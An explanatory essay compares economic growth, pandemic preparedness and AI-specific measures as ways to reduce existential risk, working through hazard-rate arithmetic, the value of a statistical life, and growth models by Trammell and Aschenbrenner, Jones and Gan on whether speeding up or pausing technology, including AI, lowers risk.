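# Reducing existential risk: how economic growth, pandemic preparedness and AI-specific measures compare as policy priorities

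## What existential risk is and how policies against it are compared

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers who study these risks worry most about nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Governments and private funders can try to reduce the risks through several kinds of policy, which compete for the same budgets and officials' time.

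One option is to promote general economic growth, on the theory that richer societies can spend more on safety. Coefficient Giving's *Abundance & Growth* fund is a philanthropic example. A second option, called differential technological development, is to speed up protective inventions such as vaccines and slow down dangerous ones. Pandemic preparedness covers measures to prevent, detect and contain outbreaks, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. AI-specific measures include safety research, testing and rules for developers. They depend on whether the concern is narrow AI, which is built for a limited range of tasks, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most tasks. General resilience means food reserves, refuges and other preparations that help people survive any kind of disaster and rebuild afterwards.

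### Existential risk and global catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is defined by its permanence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), therefore includes outcomes other than extinction, such as a civilisation that survives but stagnates permanently, or one that reaches advanced technology in a form that is irreparably bad. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, gave two examples: a collapse so damaging that the survivors remain foragers forever, and a worldwide totalitarian regime that nobody can escape. The exact definition is still disputed. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys rival definitions, which differ, for instance, over whether to judge an event by what actually follows it or by the prospects it destroyed at the time.

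A global catastrophe is a worldwide disaster from which humanity may recover. The death toll required to count as one varies widely. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, set the threshold at 5 billion deaths. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses forecasts from the XPT, a tournament that set it at 10% of humanity. The paper's author suspects that a loss of that size would not permanently change civilisation's course.

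Nuclear war shows how much global catastrophic risk and existential risk can differ. Shulman and Thornley report that Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next hundred years at about 5%, but the existential risk from nuclear war at only about 0.1%, because he expects humanity to recover from most such wars, even if slowly. A treaty that halved both figures would reduce the chance of a global catastrophe by 2.5 percentage points and existential risk by 0.05 points. If a war would kill 5 billion people, the treaty would avert 125 million expected deaths. By contrast, a self-sufficient refuge would save few people during the disaster but might determine whether anyone rebuilds.

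How much weight to give the smaller figure is a moral question. Bostrom cites a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see a larger difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. He disagreed, because only the second war ends all later history. Someone who gives no weight to people not yet born will agree with the majority.

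### Hazard rates and the chance of survival

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Added up over time, it gives the cumulative risk, H. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, an economic model of technology and survival, use the standard formula that connects the two to the probability of survival:

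survival probability = e^(−H)

If the hazard rate is 0.2% a year for 200 years, cumulative risk is 0.002 × 200 = 0.4, and humanity's chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe over that period is e^(−0.4), or about 67%. This is higher than the 60% found by subtracting 0.4 from 1, because such a catastrophe can happen only once and the subtraction also counts later risk in futures where it has already happened.

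There are two ways to improve the odds in this example. Halving the hazard to 0.1% lowers H to 0.2 and raises the chance of survival to 82%. Getting through the dangerous period in 100 years, with the hazard unchanged, has the same effect.

If the 0.2% annual hazard never ended, the probability of survival would fall to 14% after a thousand years and to 2% after two thousand. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that long-run survival is possible only if cumulative risk stays finite, which requires the hazard to fall towards zero fast enough. A hazard of 0.2% a year in the first century that halved in every later century would meet this condition. The centuries would contribute 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and so on to cumulative risk, and the total would never exceed 0.4. The "time of perils" hypothesis holds that risk is high now and will later fall in some such way. Natural dangers add little to the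 risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that they amount to less than one chance in 870,000 a year, or about 0.02% over two centuries.

Work on one existential risk is worth more when other people are making progress on the rest, because there is more of a future left to protect. Hazards from separate sources add, so if AI contributes 0.3 and pandemics 0.1 (invented figures), the total is 0.4. Eliminating only the pandemic hazard then raises the chance of survival from 67% to 74%, a gain of 7 points. If the AI hazard has already been eliminated, it raises the chance from 90% to 100%, a gain of 10 points.

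### State risk and transition risk

A family living in a house with faulty wiring runs a small risk every night, so their total risk grows the longer they stay. The danger of a first parachute jump, by contrast, comes from the jump itself, so waiting a year doesn't reduce it unless the jumper uses the year to train or get a better parachute.

Existential risks can be divided into state risks, which accrue for as long as the world stays at a given level of technology, and transition risks, or step risks, which come from the move to a new technology. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Its example of a state risk is an asteroid strike, which is more likely to have happened by 2030 than by 2029, and its clearest example of a step risk is AI. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner class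 the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons as a state risk, and a frontier virology laboratory and the building of an AI with unknown but immediate effects as transition risks.

State risk is a reason to hurry towards a safer condition, but transition risk gives no general reason to hurry or to wait. The case for delay depends on what people do with the time. The exception is when pace itself is dangerous, for instance if running several risky experiments at once is worse than running them one after another. According to *Superintelligence 27*, part of a reading guide to Bostrom's book, he is suspicious of fast progress in computer hardware because he thinks the state risks of a world without advanced AI are low compared with the transition risk of building it. Anyone who thinks the state risks are greater has a reason to want advanced AI sooner.

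### Putting a value on lower risk

Expected value is the size of a benefit multiplied by the probability of getting it. Bostrom estimates that the Earth alone could support at least 10^16 future human lives. On that figure, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. If possible future people count in full, this calculation makes almost any effective measure against extinction look better than almost any other use of money. It is much less useful for choosing among such measures, because when two policies protect the same future, the value of that future cancels out and the comparison depends on how much each policy reduces the risk for its cost.

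Governments use a more modest unit, the value of a statistical life (VSL), based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. Officials estimate this from surveys, or from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs and the amount buyers spend on things like smoke alarms. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,420 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death, so the VSL would be $14.2 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), with its yearly updates, gives this value for 2025, up from $11.8 million for 2021. At this value, a measure that lowered the risk of death for each of 330 million Americans by one in a million would prevent 330 expected deaths and be worth about $4.7 billion.

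Officials can use the value of a statistical life (VSL) to compare a pandemic programme with a road barrier without taking a view about the far future. But the VSL is estimated from small risks to individuals, and it is far from obvious that it applies to a disaster that would kill nearly everybody at once.

Costs and benefits also fall in different years, so analysts discount later ones at a fixed annual rate. One reason is that money not spent today could earn a return elsewhere. The long-standing US rules set rates of 3% and 7% for agencies. The Biden administration replaced these with a uniform 2% (EDGI, *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*). In February 2025 the White House budget office withdrew the new rules and brought back the 2003 version (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). A benefit of $1 billion that arrives in fifty years is worth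 $372 million today at 2%, $228 million at 3% and $34 million at 7%. If it arrives in ten years, it is still worth about half as much even at 7%. High rates therefore favour measures that work quickly, such as stockpiles of protective equipment, over slow ones such as general growth.

Discounting over centuries gives results that few people accept. The economist and politician Andrew Leigh notes in a University of Tasmania lecture that, at a 5% discount rate, one life today is worth more than 8 billion lives five hundred years from now (*The economics of human extinction*, Australian Treasury, 2026).

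### What the next dollar buys

Philanthropic funders often compare causes by asking how large a problem is, how much others already spend on it and how readily it yields to further effort. An EA Forum history of this scheme of scale (or importance), neglectedness and tractability credits it to Holden Karnofsky, who developed it around 2013 at the organisation that is now Coefficient Giving. In 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt turned the questions into quantities for the careers-advice group 80,000 Hours:

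- scale = good done per 1% of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved per 1% increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources per extra dollar

When the factors are multiplied together, the middle terms cancel and leave the good done per extra dollar, which is what a funder needs to know. The size of the risk is only one factor in that quantity, as the invented example below shows. It assumes that both risks are equally tractable, and that a small budget increase removes a proportional share of the risk that doubling the budget would remove.

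| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe this century | 10% | 1% |
| Present budget | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Share of the risk that a doubled budget would remove | 5% | 5% |
| Budget increase from another $100 million | 1% | 100% |
| Risk removed by another $100 million | 0.005 points | 0.05 points |

Risk A is ten times as large as Risk B, but the next $100 million does ten times as much good against B. A second $100 million for B is only a 50% increase in its budget and removes about half as much risk as the first. By the time B's budget reaches $1 billion, extra money does equal good against either risk. A ranking of priorities can therefore go out of date when a large funder enters or leaves.

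Real cases are harder, mainly because nobody can observe how tractable a risk is when the event has never happened. For some measures, it is unclear even whether they lower or raise the risk. Research meant for defence, for example, can also help attackers. The scores also depend on how a problem is defined, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* concedes that a motivated person can make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it. Spending on pandemics, for instance, looks large if it includes ordinary public health and small if it covers only engineered pathogens.

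### Why markets and governments buy too little safety

Protection against extinction is a global public good because everyone benefits from it, including those who paid nothing. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so if it pays for a measure alone, only roughly 4% of the lives saved are American. Every country therefore has an incentive to wait for others to pay. Shulman and Thornley consider a $1 trillion programme that lowers the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over a decade. On their conservative assumptions, the programme costs too much for the United States to fund alone, though it would be worthwhile for a coalition that shared the cost. Companies face a similar problem, since a more capable product earns them money while much of the benefit of a safer one goes to rivals and the public.

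Most of the people who would benefit from humanity's survival do not exist yet. They cannot vote, buy insurance or sue, as Leigh observes in the Australian Treasury lecture, and government budgets provide for their interests only if living people care enough to do so. Ord has suggested official representatives for future generations, perhaps with seats in a legislature.

Voters also cannot see a disaster that was prevented. A government that tightens laboratory security may prevent a pandemic, but the public will see only the expense, whereas it can watch a crisis response on the news. Nobody has experienced human extinction, and private donors too tend to choose causes based on personal experience or recent events, according to Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection*. They therefore do not reliably fund prevention when governments neglect it.

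These forces affect every type of measure, but not equally. Firms and governments already pursue growth because it raises incomes now, but they neglect its effect on survival. Better disease surveillance also helps in ordinary outbreaks, which justifies part of its cost. Refuges for rebuilding civilisation do little for anyone alive today, and Shulman and Thornley expect governments to fund them only if citizens come to value the distant future for its own sake.

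## The case for growth as a source of safety

The case for growth as a safety policy rests on two claims. A world that develops faster spends fewer years exposed to each danger that arises during development, and richer people are willing to give up more consumption for protection. If both are true, general support for science and investment can lower existential risk even though some of the resulting technologies are dangerous.

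The theory comes mostly from one paper, *Existential Risk and Growth*, which has changed a good deal since Leopold Aschenbrenner drafted it alone in 2019. In his 2020 version, the hazard rises with consumption, and inventors choose between ordinary technology and safety technology. Philip Trammell, an economist who had supervised the first draft, joined as co-author for the 2024 version. In its simpler model, technology grows by itself and a planner decides how much consumption to sacrifice for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concluded that faster development typically raises risk only if policy fails badly or if the acceleration is itself very dangerous. In the December 2025 abstract, they wrote instead that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". A version dated 5 January 2026 still separates state risk from transition risk, and *Risk Ceilings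 and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies that distinction to pauses in AI development.

### Less time at each dangerous level

Suppose first that the annual hazard depends only on the level of technology. Doubling the speed of technological progress then halves the time the world spends at each level. In the earlier example of a 0.2% annual hazard lasting 200 years, the hazardous period shrinks to 100 years, which cuts the cumulative hazard from 0.4 to 0.2 and raises the chance of survival from 67% to 82%.

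The general version is a change of variables. If δ is the hazard rate, A the level of technology and t time, cumulative risk X is

X = ∫ δ(A_t) dt = ∫ δ(A) × (dA/dt)^(−1) dA

The first integral adds up the hazard year by year. The second adds it up level by level, multiplying the hazard at each level by the time the world spends there, which is one divided by the speed of progress. The world passes through every level whether progress is fast or slow, so speed changes only how long it spends at each one.

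Faster growth lowers total risk even if the next few levels are more dangerous than the present one. It brings the dangerous years forward, so people living through the acceleration will see the annual risk go up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an illusion of risky growth, because the world also leaves the dangerous levels sooner and total risk falls. The effect is less clear for a burst of growth that a later slowdown cancels out, because the burst only moves the world to a different hazard for a while, which may be higher or lower.

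If the hazard never falls fast enough to keep cumulative risk finite, a temporary acceleration can't prevent catastrophe, but a permanent one sometimes can because it makes the hazard fall faster from then on.

### Why standing still is not safe

If technology stopped advancing, the annual risk of catastrophe would stay the same, and a catastrophe would eventually happen. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The annual risk may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs, high-emission industrialisation and biological hazards again. If such shocks kept recurring, one of these repeated centuries would presumably end in catastrophe.

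Very slow growth has the same problem. In the model with a planner, described below, survival is impossible if technology grows only in proportion to time or to the square of time. Under the model's main parameters, technology must grow faster than the fifth power of time for survival to be possible. Steady exponential growth meets this condition at any positive rate, though a lower rate means more risk along the way.

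Other writers argue against stagnation without the mathematics. The economist Tyler Cowen's blog post *Stagnation is the real risk* (Marginal Revolution, 2020) quotes Aschenbrenner's point that people value life more as they grow richer, and so care more about existential risk. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill compares humanity to a climber on a cliff without a rope, who will tire and fall if she stays where she is. James Pethokoukis argues in *AI acceleration*, an essay in the newsletter Faster, Please!, that rich, technologically advanced countries can deal with problems as they arise if they are adequately governed, and so need less foresight.

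None of this settles how fast technology should advance. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, a post on the Progress Forum, accepts that freezing technology would not keep society safe. But it describes the choice as a trade-off between two sets of risks, and says people who agree on this can still disagree about whether to accelerate, steer or stop.

### Safeguards that arrive on a fixed schedule

The change of variables assumes that everything affecting the hazard speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give their own example of what can happen when it doesn't. The hazard is technology multiplied by a safety factor x, where a lower x means better protection:

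δ = A × x, with x = (1 + t)^(−2) and A = (1 + t)^k

Here safeguards improve over time regardless of how fast technology advances, and k sets the pace of technology. If k is below 1, cumulative risk is finite and equals 1/(1 − k). With no growth (k = 0), cumulative risk is 1 and the chance of survival is 37%; with k = 0.5, the risk is 2 and the chance is 14%. If k is 1 or more, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

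In this example slower is always safer, and stagnation is safest, because protection keeps improving while the danger stays the same. Some real safeguards may also improve with time regardless of how fast research moves. Countries need time to negotiate treaties and train inspectors, and doubling the pace of research doesn't double the pace of either. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, add that people learn about some dangers only by waiting, for instance when a side effect takes years to appear. They also show how to extend their model to cases where waiting gives people time to reduce the harm.

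The case for growth therefore depends on how safeguards respond to growth.

### Why a richer society buys more safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner model that response with a planner, an imaginary government that chooses the best policy for its citizens. Each year the planner decides what share of possible consumption people may enjoy. The rest goes to safety, either as spending on services such as pandemic detection or as income lost through bans on risky production. The hazard rate is

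δ = δ̄ A^α x^β

- A is the level of technology, measured by the most that people could consume.
- x is the share of that amount they do consume, so actual consumption C equals A times x.
- α is the percentage by which the hazard rises when technology rises by 1% and x stays the same.
- β is the percentage by which the hazard falls when x falls by 1%.
- δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall scale.

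In the simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling technology doubles the hazard if policy stays the same, and halving the share consumed cuts the hazard to a quarter. A society that doubled its technology but kept its old level of consumption would halve the share it consumed, so it would end up with half its original hazard. Assuming that β is larger than α therefore means that a society can use the proceeds of growth to become safer without becoming poorer. If β were no larger than α, people could avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption shrink towards zero, and the pace of growth would make no difference.

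As people become richer, the planner becomes willing to give up a larger share of consumption for safety, for two reasons. First, people get less from an extra dollar as their consumption rises, and γ measures how quickly that value falls. At γ = 1.5, someone whose consumption has doubled gets only 35% as much from the next dollar. Giving up 1% of consumption now means giving up twice as many dollars, but it hurts only 71% as much as before. Second, the future becomes more valuable because people in it will live better.

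Once the planner has begun to make sacrifices, the best policy satisfies

C^(1−γ) = β × δ × v

where v is the value the planner places on civilisation's future. The left side is the cost of a small proportional cut in consumption, and the right side is the benefit of the safety it buys. If γ is above 1, the left side shrinks as consumption grows, while v approaches a ceiling. The hazard δ therefore has to fall. At γ = 1.5, it eventually halves each time consumption quadruples.

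In a poor society, by contrast, consumption is so valuable that even the first sacrifice isn't worth making, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard rises along with technology. Past some level of wealth, the planner starts spending on safety and the hazard begins to fall. This rise and fall is called the existential risk Kuznets curve. *Securing posterity*, Aschenbrenner's essay for general readers in Works in Progress, compares it to the environmental Kuznets curve, a theory that pollution grows early in development and shrinks once people are rich enough to care about clean air.

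The curve gives an economic reason to believe in a time of perils. People may now be rich enough to build technologies that could destroy them but too poor to pay much for protection. This result doesn't require a planner with special concern for distant generations. In the simulation, the planner discounts the future at an ordinary 2% a year. The prospect of faster growth also improves safety before the growth arrives, because a planner who expects a better future has more reason to protect it.

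Survival depends on γ being above 1. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow for the cumulative hazard to stay finite. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level. In both cases catastrophe is eventually certain. Macroeconomic estimates of γ are commonly between 1 and 2, which supports the case for growth. But economists derive those estimates from ordinary decisions about work and saving, and applying them to what governments would pay to avoid extinction is a large extrapolation.

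### How much survival growth would buy

The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Technology grows by 2% a year. The hazard is about 0.1% a year today, peaks at slightly under 0.2% around the middle of this century, and then falls very slowly, eventually at a rate of about 0.4% a year. The chance of survival from now on is about 65%.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a sudden 22% rise in the level of technology, equal to ten years of growth. It would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same formula, permanently raising the growth rate from 2% to 2.2% would add about 2.6 points, not counting any extra safety the planner buys in anticipation. Halving the hazard for the next 25 years by some other means would add about 1.1 points.

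These are large benefits if the future is as valuable as Bostrom thinks. But permanently raising the world's growth rate by a tenth is far more than a single funder could achieve, so the size of the benefit per dollar is much less certain than its direction. The figures are also weak evidence about the actual level of risk or when it will peak, because the authors took today's hazard from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change and chose some of the other parameters to make the curve easy to see.

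The benefits also arrive late. A commenter in the EA Forum thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* pointed out that if risk is low now and the coming peak is very high, stagnation might be better than going through the peak. This can be true over a limited period. In the simulation, freezing technology today would give about a 90% chance of surviving the next hundred years, against about 86% on the growth path. Growth gives better odds of survival only after more than two centuries, so the safety argument for growth depends on giving weight to later generations. People who care only about the next century would need to justify growth by higher living standards.

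The commenter also suggested spending a larger share of resources on safety without slowing growth, which is consistent with the model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies, since one of the main ways growth helps is by bringing about strict regulation sooner. But they recommend encouraging technological advances despite the short-term hazards, and would support safety measures today only if these are well targeted and do little harm to general progress.

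### When the danger comes from change itself

So far the danger has come from the level of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent transition risk by adding the speed of progress to the hazard:

δ = δ̄ A^α (dA/dt)^ζ x^β

The number ζ measures how the hazard responds to speed. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the annual hazard but halves the number of years it lasts, so cumulative risk stays the same if policy doesn't change. The economist Charles Jones makes this assumption in his work on AI, where dangerous experiments are like trigger pulls in Russian roulette. If ζ is above 1, doubling the speed more than doubles the annual hazard, so faster growth adds to the risk. Stopping altogether removes the transition risk, because nobody carries out the later experiments.

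In practice both kinds of risk are present. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the 200-year example also involves a transition risk of 0.1, which doubles whenever the speed doubles (ζ = 2).

| Speed of progress | State risk | Transition risk | Cumulative risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the present speed | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 43% |
| Present speed | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 61% |
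| Double | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 67% |
| Four times | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 61% |

The safest speed here is double the present one, and going faster than that increases risk. The December 2025 version gives the general result that the risk-minimising growth rate can be finite, but is positive as long as there is any state risk. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, reproduces the passage.

The safest rate, though positive, may be lower than today's. If the transition risk at today's rate were 1.6 instead of 0.1, the safest rate would be half of today's. The theorem rules out stopping forever, which few people propose, but it doesn't settle whether the world should slow down. That depends on the sizes of the two risks, which nobody has measured.

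With the right policy, a brief acceleration can lower risk even if ζ is somewhat above 1. When several dangerous experiments take place at once, one safety measure may cover them all, as when health agencies test wastewater for signs of an outbreak. The planner then gets more protection for the same sacrifice of consumption. This doesn't work for safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy for itself. It also requires the planner to be sacrificing consumption already, which in the simulation begins only about 25 years from now. The paper calls that late start an unappealing feature of its simple formula and shows that changes to the formula can remove it.

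### The argument applied to AI

Pethokoukis concludes from the 2024 paper that slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all. That conclusion goes well beyond the paper's results. The main theorem is about speeding up all technology together, while AI policy concerns one technology. Building a new AI can also be a transition risk, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that speed has an ambiguous effect on risks of that kind.

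Gan's model addresses the question more directly. It follows a single AI company from when AI fully automates software engineering to when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which takes 18 months at full speed. Keeping a model in use creates state risk, and developing a stronger one creates transition risk. The numbers come from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which puts the chance of an irreversible loss of control at 75% in its worked example.

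If safety research achieves nothing, slowing AI development raises the risk, as the growth argument implies. Limits on research computing that extend development from 18 months to 30 raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer with each dangerous model. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, a twelve-month pause at the start, with computing power moved from capability research to safety, cuts the probability from 75% to 15%. The same pause raises the risk if it begins after about month 17, because by then the current model is already dangerous and little development remains for the new knowledge to make safer.

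The timing of a pause matters even if nobody learns anything from it. The company's computing power keeps growing while it waits, so afterwards it moves faster through the later and more dangerous levels. In Gan's scenario, a twelve-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points in this way. The pause reduces risk by the same mechanism as in the growth argument, which is less time spent at dangerous levels. The result assumes that transition risk is proportional to speed. If the risk rises more steeply, the faster progress after the pause could cancel the gain.

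The growth argument is therefore a good objection to pauses that start late and produce no new protection, but a much weaker one to an early pause that people use for safety research.

### Can money buy down the danger?

The philosopher David Thorstad considers the 2020 model the best available argument for believing in a time of perils, but he still criticises it. According to an EA Forum *Summary* of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he objects that the model makes consumption the source of existential risk, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology. Consuming less would not make a society safe from engineered pathogens.

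Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that the 2024 model is robust to this criticism, because the curve still appears in the new formula, where technology raises the hazard directly through α. That answers the objection as Thorstad stated it, but his underlying doubt now applies to the assumption that β exceeds α, which means that money can always offset the dangers that new technology adds. This is believable for some dangers, since a rich country can afford better ventilation, faster vaccine production and constant monitoring for new diseases. It is harder to be confident about an AI that people can no longer correct, because there may be no known safety measure to buy.

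Historical evidence gives some support to the idea that richer societies put more into safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* states that the data are consistent with standard economic models in which societies increasingly prioritise safety over growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that about $100 million went specifically to reducing existential risk in 2020, and apparently nothing three centuries earlier, when people barely had the concept. They think the true figure for 2020 is much higher, because it should include spending with other main purposes and income lost to regulation. But higher safety spending doesn't show that the hazard is falling or will fall.

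### Rivalry and other policy failures

Carl Shulman raised a different objection in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft. He argued that governments take dangerous risks because they fear their rivals. A country afraid of conquest will spend on weapons and hazardous technology no matter how much its citizens consume. If countries solved their conflicts and understood the risks, they could already have high consumption and very low existential risk. On this view the remedy is cooperation, and it is unclear why growth would bring that about.

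The authors reply that growth lowers risk even if policy is imperfect today, as long as governments weigh safety against consumption properly now or eventually. Only a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse this result. Citing Shulman and Thornley, they acknowledge that present policy may be far from optimal even by conventional standards, and they call for more research on what distorts it.

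Governments commonly undervalue safety because they ignore its benefits to other countries. Suppose they count only 4% of the total benefit, roughly the American share of the world's population. A rough calculation with the simulation's parameters then puts the peak in the hazard more than a century later and makes it about ten times as high. The chance of survival falls from 65% to about 1%. The hazard still follows a Kuznets curve, and faster growth still helps. Doubling the growth rate forever would raise the chance of survival from 1% to about 10%, but persuading governments to count the whole benefit would restore it to 65%. If selfish national policy is the main problem, cooperation would improve the chance of survival far more than faster growth would.

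Wealth may somewhat reduce the fear of a rival. Currie (2026), in *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, models competitors who race because winning raises their consumption, and finds that they eventually become rich enough to stop. But the outcome is often worse than what a single planner would choose. The result also covers only this motive, and a government that races to avoid conquest wants security, which higher consumption at home doesn't provide.

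### How much weight the models can bear

Ben Snodin and Alex Holness-Tofts, with input from Trammell, examined the 2020 model in a series that ends with *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*. They knew of minor errors in the draft and thought correcting them might change one or more conclusions. Another participant in the 2019 discussion agreed with Shulman and called the paper a simple model that probably shouldn't change people's beliefs much.

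The 2024 rewrite addresses part of this criticism. It drops the old two-sector economy, and an appendix derives general results that don't rely on the particular formula for the hazard. The simplest and most secure result is that if the economy stagnates permanently while the hazard is above zero, catastrophe eventually follows. The claim that faster growth today would make survival more likely is less secure, because it requires that wealth can buy safety, that governments eventually want to buy it, and that the dangers of rapid change are not too great.

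The timescale is another difficulty. One reader of the 2019 draft asked why its graphs covered hundreds of years when most discussions of AI risk concern the next 20 to 100. In the simulation, growth reduces risk by making people richer and more cautious over several generations. That may be too slow if the main danger is a transition to advanced AI within a few decades. At 2% annual growth, incomes rise by only about half in twenty years. At γ = 1.5, a rise of that size would eventually lower the hazard that a planner accepts by less than a fifth.

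## The case for steering or slowing dangerous technology

The growth models treat technology as a single quantity, but a vaccine and a new weapon have very different effects on the chance of survival. Ben Snodin and Alex Holness-Tofts similarly point out in *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3* that the 2020 growth model assumes all consumer goods are equally risky, whereas in reality people might discover a dangerous product and decide not to make it. People who want to steer technology care less about its overall pace than about which inventions arrive and in what order.

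### Research as Russian roulette

Much of the economics behind this view comes from Charles Jones of Stanford University. In the simplest model in Jones's *Life and Growth* (2016), nearly every new idea makes people richer, but a few ideas kill. Each generation decides whether to do research. With probability 1 − π, research raises consumption by a proportion g, and with probability π it kills the whole generation. In a 2013 draft, Jones shows that research is worth the risk roughly when

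g > π/(1 − π) × v

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones later put v at about 6 for the United States, where a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000. If research raises consumption by 2%, people should then accept a risk of death of up to about 1 in 300.

The acceptable risk shrinks as people get richer. γ measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as consumption rises. At γ = 2, doubling consumption raises v from 6 to 13, and the acceptable risk falls to about 1 in 650. Eventually even a tiny risk is too much, and society stops doing research. The same thing happens at γ = 1, only much later. If γ is below 1, research can go on forever.

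Stopping research is the only way to be safe in this model. In Jones's fuller version, researchers can also work on life-saving ideas, such as medicines, seat belts and pollution controls. Research then never ends, but scientists and workers move from consumer goods to life-saving ones, and consumption might grow by 1% a year instead of 4%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also start from the rising value of life, and infer that growth will eventually make societies careful. In Jones's model, that care would involve a large change in what people invent.

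### How much extinction risk is faster growth worth?

*The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) applies the same reasoning to artificial intelligence. In the simpler of two models in the 2023 working paper, an AI raises consumption by 10% for every year it runs, but each year also carries a risk of human extinction. In this model, people should keep the AI running until v equals the growth rate divided by the annual risk.

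If the annual risk is 1%, that ratio is 10, so v has to rise from 6 to 10. Under logarithmic utility (γ = 1), v rises so slowly that consumption must first grow 55-fold. This takes 40 years and carries a 33% chance of extinction. At γ = 2, consumption needs to rise by only 57%, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% chance. If the annual risk is 2%, the ratio is 5, already below v, so people should never switch the AI on. Jones made up both risk figures to show how sensitive the answer is.

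In his other model, the risk of extinction arises only once, when society adopts the AI. If people survive, consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%, or immediately becomes infinite. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting in each case.

| | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
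| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Infinite wealth is worth only a 7% risk because, when γ is above 1, there is a maximum amount of wellbeing that consumption can provide. At γ = 2, the average American already has six-sevenths of that maximum. Infinite consumption would supply the last seventh, but ordinary growth would supply half of that anyway, once later benefits are discounted. The AI therefore adds only a fourteenth of the maximum, or about 7%.

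Longer lives have no such ceiling. In the columns with a halved death rate, AI cuts annual deaths from 1% of the population to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Jones's formula adds the death rate to the discount rate on the future, so halving the death rate lowers the total from 2% to 1.5%. This makes the future worth a third more, which alone would justify a 25% risk.

If AI brings only higher consumption, people who care more about distant generations should accept less risk, and the acceptable risk falls towards zero as they discount the future less. But if AI also lengthens lives, giving the future more weight can push the acceptable risk above 90%. This is because births continue at the same rate while deaths fall, so the population grows faster forever, and the planner counts everyone in it. Jones also considers a world with a fixed number of births a year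 and no discounting, where doubling lifespans justifies a 50% risk.

The longevity result depends on population ethics as well as medicine. The blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* models a case in which AI raises annual population growth from 1% to 2%. The acceptable risk is then 52% if every additional person counts fully, and 8% if the value of additional people diminishes sharply. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. He acknowledges that many people disagree, and that their view would lower the acceptable risk.

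### Adding ordinary growth and a pause

Jones's limits come from a choice between adopting the AI now and never adopting it. A 29% limit isn't a good reason to accept a 20% risk if a few years of work could reduce that risk to 5%. Jones himself says it may be best to wait until the risk can't be lowered any further.

In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, Houlden first assumes that the economy would grow 2% a year without AI, so people give up less by switching the AI off. With nearly logarithmic utility, 10% annual growth with AI and a 1% annual existential risk, the optimal time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15, and the total risk that people should accept falls from about 31% to 14%.

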